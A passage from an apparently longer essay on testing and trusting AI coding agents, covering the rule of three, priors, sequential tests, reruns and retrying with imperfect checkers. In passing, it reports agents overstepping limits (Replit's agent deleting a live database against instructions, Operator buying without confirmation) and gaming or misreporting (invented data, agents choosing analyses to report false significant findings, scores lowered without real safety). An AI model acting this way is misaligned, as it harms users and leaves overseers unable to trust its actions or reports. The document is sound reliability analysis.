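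Redesigns are slow to test, so the firm may also want to look for work in the present job that resembles the next one. Benson and colleagues found that sellers who had shared credit with more coworkers tended to become better managers, although firms were less likely to promote them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared borderline cases. For an agent, such work might include bugs that require changes to several parts of the system or a choice between two designs.

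**Widening one dimension at a time.** If a firm moves an agent from checked repairs on web pages to unchecked redesigns of a database, it changes the size of the task, the kind of code and the amount of checking at once. If the work goes badly, the firm won't know which change was responsible. It could instead begin with a larger change to the web pages and have an engineer approve the agent's plan before work starts.

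Many developers seem to want this kind of control. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59 percent of answers about what would justify more autonomy mentioned limits on the agent, a clear view of its actions or the ability to reverse them. One developer wanted to decide "exactly what the agent can access, modify, delete, or deploy" without supervising every step. These answers don't show whether gradual widening prevents bad promotions. Even with gradual widening, an agent might manage large changes to familiar code and small changes to unfamiliar code but fail at large changes to unfamiliar code, so the firm has to test that combination too.

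In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built a coding agent that adjusts its own autonomy over many sessions based on how a developer reacts to it. They had surveyed 21 software engineers and found that the engineers' preferred oversight changed over time. Such a system could avoid many unnecessary approvals. But it responds to the developer's trust, so if the developer assumes the agent finds the same tasks hard as people do, the agent may gain autonomy on the wrong tasks.

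Because an agent is easy to demote, the firm can also use Peter and Hull's process deliberately, by giving an agent harder work until it fails and then moving it back a step. The firm has to count every attempt, because an agent with a 25 percent chance of passing a trial by luck has a 68 percent chance of passing at least once in four tries. It also has to wait at each step for failures to appear, or the agent could be several steps beyond its competence before it first fails.

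## What a clean record says about rare failures

A firm that gives an agent more freedom also has to consider failures it has never seen. An agent that correctly fixes 95 percent of bugs might also delete the firm's live database once in several thousand runs. The firm can't learn this rate by waiting for deletions, because even one would do too much damage. It has only a record of runs without a deletion.

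### The rule of three

Suppose the agent deletes the database with probability p on each bug, whatever happened on the others. The chance of n bugs in a row without a deletion is then (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

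p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs is about 3/n, so a failure rate of 1 percent is still possible after 300 clean runs. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one of those runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the firm needs about 47,000 runs in total to reach the same bound.

In the staged trial described earlier, engineers checked 200 patches before the firm relaxed its checks. That was enough to distinguish a 95 percent success rate from an 89 percent one. But even if none of the 200 runs deleted anything, the deletion rate could still be 1.5 percent.

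### How much the prior matters

A bound of 1 percent means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 percent would have had only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 1 percent. To say how likely the next failure is, the firm has to start from a prior belief about the failure rate.

If a firm treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any runs, then after n clean runs it should estimate the chance of failure on the next run as 1/(n + 2). If it instead knows that similar agents delete a database about once in 10,000 runs, and gives that belief the weight of 10,000 runs, its estimate should be 1/(n + 10,000).

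| Clean runs | All rates equally likely at first | About 1 in 10,000 expected at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 302 | 1 in 10,300 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 3,002 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 30,002 | 1 in 40,000 |

After the same 300 clean runs, the first firm's estimate is 34 times the second's. The second firm's belief is equivalent to 10,000 runs, and the estimates come close only once the record is longer than that. But a common alternative to the first prior, which puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1, gives an estimate that stays at about half the first firm's however long the clean record gets.

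After 1,000 clean runs, a firm that began with the first prior should expect only an even chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean. The second firm should put that chance at 92 percent.

### The loss that a record can't exclude

Suppose a deleted database costs the firm $500,000. Without review, an agent that fixes 95 percent of bugs is worth an average of $75 per bug, before counting deletions. Delegation therefore pays only if the agent deletes the database less than once in about 6,700 bugs.

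The agent has now worked on 1,000 bugs without a deletion. By the rule of three, its rate of deleting the database could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would lose the firm an average of $1,500 per bug, 20 times what it gains. The firm would need 20,000 bugs without a deletion to bring that loss down to $75, the amount it gains per bug. If it can't wait that long, its decision depends on its prior. If it started by giving all deletion rates equal weight, its expected loss is now about $500 per bug, and it should stop delegating. If it started with an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000, its expected loss is about $45 per bug, and it should continue.

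An agent whose true rate of deleting the database is once in 5,000 bugs costs the firm an average of $100 per bug in deletions, which is more than the agent earns. It still has an 82 percent chance of completing its first 1,000 bugs without a deletion. Reviewing its patches wouldn't prevent a deletion, because the deletion happens during the run, before an engineer has a patch to read.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had praised Replit's coding agent only days earlier, reported that it had deleted his project's live database, though he had told it to make no further changes without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones. Lemkin had learned from several good days of work that the agent could build software, but by the rule of three, even 100 clean sessions would not have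 ruled out a deletion rate of 3 percent.

### Why testing alone falls short

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when software began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

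Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend a similarly strict requirement in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a critical system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed its bugs. They generously assumed that the rate would keep falling along the same curve. Under that assumption, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

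Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those left behind are harder to find and less worthwhile to fix. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

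Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. If human drivers have about one fatal crash in 100 million miles, a driverless fleet has to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before the rule of three shows that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software with the most demanding safety requirements, but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

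The firm's target is far easier to reach than the aircraft standard. The firm needs about 20,000 clean bugs, which a large software company might collect in a few months. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. In their example, a system that gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per input to test would need about 1.3 years of testing. They add that someone must also check each answer, which often takes longer than running the test.

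### Getting more out of fewer runs

A conservative version of the Bayesian method avoids much of the argument over priors. The firm states only what it can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the firm has taken away the agent's permission to delete data, and is 90 percent sure that this makes a deletion impossible. It has no view about how the remaining 10 percent is spread over possible failure rates. After 1,000 clean bugs, the least favourable assumption is that all of it lies on a rate of about 1 in 1,000, because a much higher rate would probably have shown itself and a much lower one would do little harm. The chance of a deletion on the next bug is then

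(0.1 × 0.001 × 0.999^1000)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^1000),

or about 1 in 25,000. The expected loss is $20 per bug, so delegation is worthwhile. If the firm is only 50 percent sure that the restriction works, the worst case rises to about 1 in 3,600, or $139 per bug, and it should wait for a longer record.

The result depends on the 90 percent, which must come from something other than the clean record, such as an engineer's inspection of the agent's permissions. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining different kinds of evidence lets engineers establish higher reliability, though not enough for the aircraft standard. A firm with a more modest target has a better chance of showing that its agent meets it.

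**Accelerated testing.** The firm can also test the agent where failure is most likely. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to speed up the testing of AI systems: running more tasks, feeding in corrupted or hostile inputs, and making the surroundings harsher, for instance by breaking tools. Suppose the firm thinks the danger comes from repairs that change the structure of the database, and one in 500 bugs in the queue needs such a repair. It stages 300 of these repairs on a copy of the database, and the agent deletes nothing. The deletion rate on these repairs is then at most about 1 percent, so they cause at most about one deletion in 50,000 bugs. To get the same bound from the ordinary queue, the firm would need 150,000 clean runs. But the staged repairs can't rule out deletions from a cause the firm didn't think of.

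Researchers with access to a model's internals can make its rare failures more common in a controlled way. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using a method called importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make it give harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one gives it once in 10, each such answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

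Their results also show that a single clean run can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. It complied with 1.6 percent of them when it gave its most likely answer once, but with 74 percent at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. Harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one bug report may not hold for a paraphrase.

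Importance sampling can go badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces one of the original model's kinds of failure. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains, the few examples that appear then get enormous weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort toward partial answers that look likely to end in failure.

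The best method also depends on which errors matter most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion on very small models. Some methods often found no failures and returned an estimate of zero. A method that tended to overestimate did best when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, which is how a firm with a $500,000 database should score them. All of this research concerns the text that models produce, but an agent's chance of deleting a database also depends on its tools and permissions.

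A firm can also count near-misses. If a permission check blocked the agent from running a delete command in six of 3,000 runs, the firm can roughly estimate how often the agent tries to run one, even though nothing was lost. Before Lemkin discovered that Replit's agent had deleted the database, he had complained that it was inventing data, so his record contained warnings while the database was still intact.

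To forecast disasters from near-misses, the firm must test its defences to find what share of dangerous commands would get past them. If the defences would fail to stop one deletion command in 100, six attempts in 3,000 runs imply one deletion in 50,000 runs. Makers of driverless cars in California similarly report disengagements, in which a car leaves its autonomous mode. These are much more common than crashes, but a company could reduce them by telling its safety drivers to intervene less, without making the cars any safer.

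### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small sample

A clean record doesn't show whether any runs came close to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that a model will do something harmful in response to each request in a test set, even if it never does. The paper then looks at how quickly this probability rises among the riskiest requests and extends the trend to a larger number of requests.

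The trend is close to a straight line on a particular scale. Each request with probability p gets a score of

−ln(−ln p),

and among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. Suppose a firm estimates the chance of a delete command for each of 1,000 bugs. One bug in 100 has a chance of at least 1 in 9 million, and the riskiest of the 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 3,000. On the logarithmic scale, −ln p has halved from 16 to 8 as the bugs became ten times rarer. If it keeps halving, the riskiest bug in 10,000 will have a chance of about 2 percent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 14 percent. The firm would have seen no deletions in its test but could still expect serious trouble at scale.

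Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. When they used only 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72 percent. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin for the firm, the difference between an expected loss of $20 per bug and one of $200.

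The forecast assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the later ones, and that the line stays straight far beyond the test set. It can be badly wrong when these assumptions fail, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They measured the chance that a model's reply to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. A forecast can be too low because the sample lacks a rare and dangerous kind of task, which no method of extending the line can reveal. In one of their experiments, such tasks made up 0.32 percent of the total, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

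Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model so that its worst cases follow the line more closely. In their two main experiments, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and about 60, and also lowered the worst-case risk. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

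Small samples can also mislead. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how quickly the most toxic outputs become rarer as toxicity increases, with and without noise added to a model's input. With 2,000 prompts per condition, the noise seemed to change this measure by 0.28, a large effect. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A standard test of whether the fitted curve matched the data did not reveal the problem, because the curve fitted well in the small sample too.

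### When the formula fails

The rule of three applies only to independent runs, and an agent's runs often aren't independent. If the 3,000 bugs in a clean record come from 30 projects, and whether the agent deletes anything depends entirely on how a project is set up, the firm has in effect observed 30 cases. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10 percent of projects, instead of 0.1 percent of bugs.

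Real records show such clustering. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four driverless-car companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and Pony AI's about three times as much. Waymo's cars seemed to be improving slightly, but after allowing for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

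A change in the tasks can make most of a record irrelevant. If only one bug in 100 gives the agent access to live data, a clean record of 3,000 bugs includes only about 30 on which it could have deleted anything. The agent could still have a deletion rate of about 10 percent on such bugs. If it then moved to a job working only with live data, it could delete a database within days without becoming any less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability can vary considerably from one user to another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another.

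A new version is a more serious problem for rare failures than for common ones. Suppose one update in ten introduces a fault that deletes the database once in 1,000 bugs. Right after any update, the chance of a deletion on the next bug is at least 1 in 10,000, even if the previous version had a million clean runs. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad repair can increase a program's unreliability without limit, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. An old record can help predict how many bugs a new version will fix, but a firm worried about deletions should count its clean runs from the date of the update.

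Finally, unnoticed failures weaken this bound, just as they inflate an ordinary success rate. If the firm notices a share d of all failures, the bound becomes 3/(dn). The firm will notice at once if an agent wipes the whole database, but it might take months to notice that an agent has deleted a few old customer records. If it would notice only one such deletion in ten, 3,000 clean runs give the same 1 percent bound as 300 would if it noticed every deletion. The firm can measure d by deleting some records from a copy of the database and seeing what share of the deletions its checks find.

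## Testing an agent that can be copied and rerun

A firm can put a coding agent through 300 tests in an afternoon to estimate how bad its worst mistakes could be. No job applicant would agree to that many. The firm can run 40 copies of the agent at once, each on a different bug, then restore the original code and set the same bugs again. Unlike an engineer, an agent without stored memory won't remember its first attempt.

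The firm can also give rival agents the same bugs. Suppose one agent fixes 85 of 100 bugs and another fixes 75. If they were given different bugs, the ten-point gap would have a standard error of 5.6 points, and one agent might have drawn easier bugs. If they were given the same bugs and their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error falls to 4.0 points, because an easy bug helps both agents. To get the same precision with different bugs, the firm would need almost 200 for each agent.

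Reruns can also expose habits that don't show in a single piece of work. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gave agents open-ended statistical analyses of simulated data with no real effect. The agents reported a statistically significant result in 97 of 99 datasets, because they kept choosing analyses that produced one. The researchers replayed an agent many times, which can't be done with a human analyst, to measure how strongly it selected its results. Correcting for this selection cut the rate of false findings to 5.1 percent, about what a valid test would give.

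Runs that start identically can still turn out differently. Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency even after setting temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero wherever they could. The remaining variation can come from rounding in the calculations and from how busy the provider's servers are.

### When to stop testing

The earlier work-sample test always used 40 bugs. If the firm checks each result as it arrives, it can often stop sooner. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the standard rule for deciding when to stop, the sequential probability ratio test.

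Suppose the firm wants to know whether an agent fixes 90 percent of its bugs or only 70 percent, and starts with even odds. A success is 9/7 times as likely from the better agent, so each success multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.29. A failure is a third as likely from the better agent, so each failure divides the odds by 3. The firm accepts the agent when the odds reach 19 to 1 in favour and rejects it when they reach 19 to 1 against. In general, if α is the chance of accepting a bad agent that the firm will tolerate and β is the chance of rejecting a good one, the limits are

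(1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α).

With both set at 5 percent, these are 19 and 1/19. One failure cancels between four and five successes, and the rule fits in a short table.

| Failures so far | Accept once the agent has attempted | Reject if the latest failure came by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 bugs | – |
| 1 | 18 bugs | – |
| 2 | 23 bugs | – |
| 3 | 28 bugs | bug 4 |
| 4 | 34 bugs | bug 9 |
| 5 | 39 bugs | bug 15 |

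The test needs an average of 23 bugs if the agent's true rate is 0.9 and 17 if it is 0.7, according to Wald's approximate formulas. The real averages are slightly higher because the odds usually overshoot the limit. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 41 bugs. No other test with the same error rates has a lower average at either 0.9 or 0.7.

An agent with a true rate of 0.8 takes longest to test, about 30 bugs on average, and the test accepts it about half the time. But the firm neither gains nor loses by accepting such an agent, because 0.8 is its threshold for delegating without review.

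Closer alternatives are much more expensive to separate. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies Wald's test to AI agents, gives the example of telling a rate of 0.9 from one of 0.8, with error limits of 5 and 10 percent. Its formulas imply an average of about 54 runs in either case. (It prints 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't follow from the formula.)

The firm has to fix the rule before it starts. If it instead keeps checking an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval and stops the first time the interval is above the threshold, it gives a bad agent many chances to pass by luck. It also shouldn't treat the success rate at the stopping point as an estimate. An agent accepted after 12 straight successes has a perfect record, but this shows only that a true success rate of 0.9 is far more likely than one of 0.7. If the firm wants an estimate, it can decide in advance how narrow an interval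 it needs and keep testing until it gets one. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes this approach to evaluating language models.

Wald's rule saves runs but not necessarily time. Testing one bug after another could take days, while 41 copies running in parallel could finish in an hour. A sensible compromise is to run copies in batches of six or so and check the odds after each batch.

### Why reruns don't replace new tasks

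Once a firm has prepared a set of test bugs, running the agent on them again is easy, and it is tempting to count every run as new evidence. Suppose the test has m tasks and the agent attempts each one k times. If the firm wants to know how the agent will do on other tasks of the same kind, the variance of its average score is

between-task variance/m + within-task variance/(mk).

Between-task variance measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from one task to another. Within-task variance measures how much its results differ between runs of the same task. Increasing k, the number of runs per task, reduces only the within-task contribution to the estimate's variance, while increasing m, the number of tasks, reduces both contributions. For a given total number of runs, the estimate is therefore most precise when every run is on a new task.

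The two kinds of agent compared earlier are the extreme cases. Suppose each succeeds 90 percent of the time, with one failing at random and the other always failing on the same tenth of tasks.

| | Fails at random | Always fails the same tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, 40 tasks run once | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Standard error, 40 tasks run eight times | 1.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Standard error, 320 tasks run once | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
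| Chance that all eight runs of a task succeed | 43% | 90% |
| Chance that at least one of eight succeeds | almost 100% | 90% |

For the second agent, 280 extra runs on the same 40 tasks add nothing to the estimate.

Researchers write the all-runs measure as pass^k and the any-run measure as pass@k. A firm that runs the agent once on each bug needs neither, since the average already gives the success rate. The all-runs measure matters when the agent will repeat the same job, such as a weekly report, and one failure would be serious. The any-run measure matters if somebody can pick out the successful attempt.

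Real agents fall between the two extremes. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of problems. Unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by only 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the most variable one. Treating a model's 495 runs under one prompt as independent would make the interval about half as wide as it should be. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

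These models wrote a single answer at a low temperature, which keeps the variation between runs small. But a small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) was similarly consistent. Over eight runs of the same 128 tasks, it never solved 83, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93 percent of tasks, compared with 78 to 79 percent for two other models.

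Results can vary more on longer and less structured work. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on each of 107 planning and optimisation problems. The agent solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 every time. Among the 34 hardest, it solved 11 at least once and one every time. A buyer who saw only how many problems it solved at least once would think it much more reliable than it is.

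In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents run businesses in a simulated marketplace, 35 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between runs of the same model. A single run's score had a reliability of 0.63, meaning that 63 percent of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between models. By the paper's formula, averaging ten runs raises the reliability to 0.94. But all the runs took place in one simulated world, so these figures might not carry over to another.

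The same limit applies to whole benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributed about 33 percent of the variation in agents' results to differences between tasks in the same benchmark and 26 percent to differences between benchmarks. Adding tasks from one benchmark reduces the uncertainty due to differences between tasks, but not the uncertainty due to differences between benchmarks. Likewise, a firm that takes all its test bugs from one project learns little about how the agent will do on its other projects.

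Some reruns are still worthwhile, because preparing a task costs more than running it. Zhou and colleagues derive the most efficient number of runs per task as

√[(within-task variance/between-task variance) × (cost of a task/cost of a run)].

The median ratio of the two variances in their data was 0.34. If preparing a test bug costs the firm $60 and a run costs $5, the formula gives two runs per bug. Two or three runs are also enough to estimate how much the agent's results vary, which is impossible with one run.

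Reruns are more useful when the firm cares about a fixed set of tasks, for instance when it checks whether an edited instruction has changed the agent's score on the firm's standard test. Differences between tasks then don't matter, but small changes still take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 repairs. Detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a one-point improvement takes about 36.

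### Choosing the best of several attempts

If an agent fixes a bug in one run out of three, the firm could run it several times and keep the patch that works, provided it can recognise that patch. With a perfect check, the chance of ending up with a correct patch is the any-run success rate. But a check that makes mistakes can let a bad patch through, and each extra run adds another opportunity for that to happen.

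*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses the case in which attempts at a task are independent and the user submits one of the accepted attempts, chosen at random. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. After N attempts, the chance of having submitted a correct answer is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but a/s, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, stays the same. No number of attempts can raise the success rate above a/s.

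This example uses the same review as earlier ones, which accepts every good patch and one bad patch in ten. The firm makes one attempt at a time and submits the first patch that passes. A good patch is worth $100, and a bad patch that passes costs $400. The gains in the table don't include the cost of runs and reviews.

| | Each attempt succeeds 60% of the time | Each attempt succeeds 10% of the time |
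|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted patches that are correct | 94% | 53% |
| Gain with one attempt | $44 | −$26 |
| Gain with up to four attempts | $68 | −$78 |
| Gain with up to 20 attempts | $69 | −$135 |

Retrying helps on the easier bug, and most of the benefit comes from the first few attempts. On the harder bug, retrying increases the loss because the agent eventually produces a bad patch that passes review. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) credits a 2024 paper by Stroebl and colleagues with showing in theory that false acceptances cap accuracy and can make it decline as the number of attempts rises.

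A firm usually doesn't know which kind of bug it has, but the number of rejected attempts is a clue. If the two kinds are equally common, a patch that passes on the first attempt is correct 84 percent of the time. This falls to 77 percent if it passes after one rejection and 62 percent after three. The firm needs 80 percent, so it should use a patch only if the first attempt passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern when human experts rechecked mathematical answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The more attempts a model needed to pass, the more often its accepted answer was wrong. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

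The formula also assumes that the checker's mistakes on different attempts are independent. They won't be if the agent keeps making the same error and the firm's tests don't cover it. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) points out that benchmark test suites also cover only a limited part of the possible inputs.

A good checker can still bring modest gains for little extra cost. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) trained a small model to compare alternative actions while a coding agent works, instead of comparing finished patches. The checker raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that MiniMax-M2.7 solved from 75.5 to 77.2 percent and increased the total cost by 9 percent. It intervened at 3.4 percent of steps. Checking every step cost much more and didn't consistently help.

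### When different models fail together

When an agent fails to fix a bug, the firm could pass the bug to an agent built on another provider's model instead of rerunning the first. This helps less if the two agents tend to fail on the same bugs. Suppose each fixes 80 percent of bugs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 4 percent of bugs, but if their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 12 percent. With that correlation, the second agent fixes another 8 percent of all bugs after the first has failed, half as many as it would if failures were independent.

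The available evidence suggests that different models' errors overlap substantially. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of 0.86 between two models' success rates. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, the interaction between task and model accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation, so there was little sign that particular models were especially good at particular tasks. This is only indirect evidence of shared errors, because models can find the same tasks hard but fail on them in different ways. Another 24 percent of the variation also had no identified source.

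Mistakes that two agents share are harder to detect than separate mistakes on a bug that both find difficult. If the agents fail on the same bug with different patches, the firm can tell from the disagreement that at least one patch is wrong. If both misread the bug report in the same way, the firm can mistake their agreement for confirmation. A firm that uses one model to check another's patches should therefore measure how often the checker accepts that particular agent's bad patches.

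### What a test still costs

Making copies of an agent is free, but running them costs money. Ge and colleagues cite a 2024 source that puts an average run of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists higher costs for leading models, measured in June 2026, of $715 for Claude 5, $760 for GPT-5.5 and $935 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those prices, the 36 runs needed to detect a one-point improvement would cost about $26,000 to $34,000. Costs also depend heavily on the benchmark. One pass of GAIA, the test of general assistants, cost $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with Claude 5.

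Grading can easily cost a firm more than computation. If a run costs $5 and an engineer's check costs $40, a test of 41 bugs costs $205 in computation and $1,640 in grading. Stopping after 23 bugs saves $810, of which $720 is for the engineer's time. Automatic tests are cheaper but miss some bad patches, so the firm still needs engineers to check a sample.

Side effects limit reruns. A firm can restore a code folder in seconds, but it can't unsend an email or easily reverse a payment. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent once made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Forty copies with the same flaw and a real credit card could make 40 purchases. Copies that share a live database can also interfere with each other, so their results are no longer independent. The firm therefore has to build a separate imitation of its systems for each copy, and any inaccuracies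 in the imitation make the test less realistic.

Shi and colleagues use less computing by ending runs whose outcome already seems clear. They trained two small classifiers on recorded runs by other agents, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. The classifiers use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and whether the agent has run any tests. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted result.

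On SWE-bench Verified, with a confidence threshold of 0.95, the system stopped about 35 percent of runs and predicted 95 percent of those correctly. This saved 26 percent of the steps, 33 percent of the input tokens and 29 percent of the output tokens. Agents' scores changed by an average of 1.1 points, and the ranking of 16 agents stayed almost the same. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 saved 63 percent of the steps but changed scores by 4.1 points.

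These results are consistent with the earlier finding that monitors can barely tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task, because a system can estimate an overall score well by recognising which tasks are hard. But the estimates aren't precise enough for every purpose. Their average error of 1.1 points is larger than the one-point improvement that takes 36 full runs to detect, and reruns won't remove the error if the classifiers misjudge an agent in the same way each time. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the estimate of one agent's score was 4.6 points too low.

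A firm testing an agent on 40 private bugs would also struggle to use early stopping, because the classifiers learn from many agents' runs on the same benchmark. If a run ends early, the tester can't see a dangerous action the agent would have taken later. Early stopping is therefore better suited to developers comparing many versions on a public benchmark than to a buyer deciding whether to trust one agent.

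### One test, many buyers

The result of testing a job applicant is mainly useful to whoever hires her, and only one firm can employ her full time. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* notes that an AI agent can be replicated to take many jobs at once, limited mainly by computing cost. One good test of an agent could therefore inform every potential buyer. This makes the test more valuable, but it also gives each buyer a reason to let someone else pay for it.

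Suppose a test costs $2,000 and a published result is worth $4,000 to each firm. Any firm would pay if it knew that nobody else would. If the firms can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each decides at random whether to pay. For a firm to be indifferent between paying and waiting, there must be a 50 percent chance that none of the others pays. With two firms, this means a 25 percent chance that nobody runs the test. With ten firms, the chance is 46 percent, even though the result is worth $40,000 in total.

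Free-riding is less of a problem when firms' tasks differ, because a firm with unusual database code can't rely on a test that used another firm's web pages. It is worst for general tests, which are useful to everyone. Buyers could share the cost of general tests through an industry body. Providers have more reason to pay than any single buyer, but also more reason to choose a test that makes their agent look good.

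A buyer who relies on published results also has to allow for the luck that helps an agent rank first. Suppose 20 agents have true success rates that average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each attempts a separate sample of 40 bugs. On average, the top score will be about 0.93, but the top scorer's true rate will be about 0.85. If all 20 had a true rate of 0.80, the top score would still average about 0.91.

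Using the same bugs for every agent makes the ranking fairer, but it doesn't remove the bias. The firm should give the winner a new set of bugs and estimate its success rate from those results alone. This takes another 40 runs, whereas a second round with human applicants would take more interviews, and the firm might lose the best candidate to another employer.

Buyers who all choose the same winning agent also share its flaws. Suppose each agent has a 1 percent chance of an undiscovered fault that corrupts dates in customer records. If 100 firms use 100 unrelated agents, on average one firm will have the fault. If they all use copies of one agent, the average is the same, but there is a 1 percent chance that every firm has the fault and none has an unaffected agent to turn to.

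The shared fault is easier to find and repair, however, because the first firm to notice it can warn the other 99, and the provider can correct every copy with one update. But investigating a strange date and writing a report take an engineer's time, and the other firms get most of the benefit. Each firm may therefore fix its own records and leave the report to someone else.
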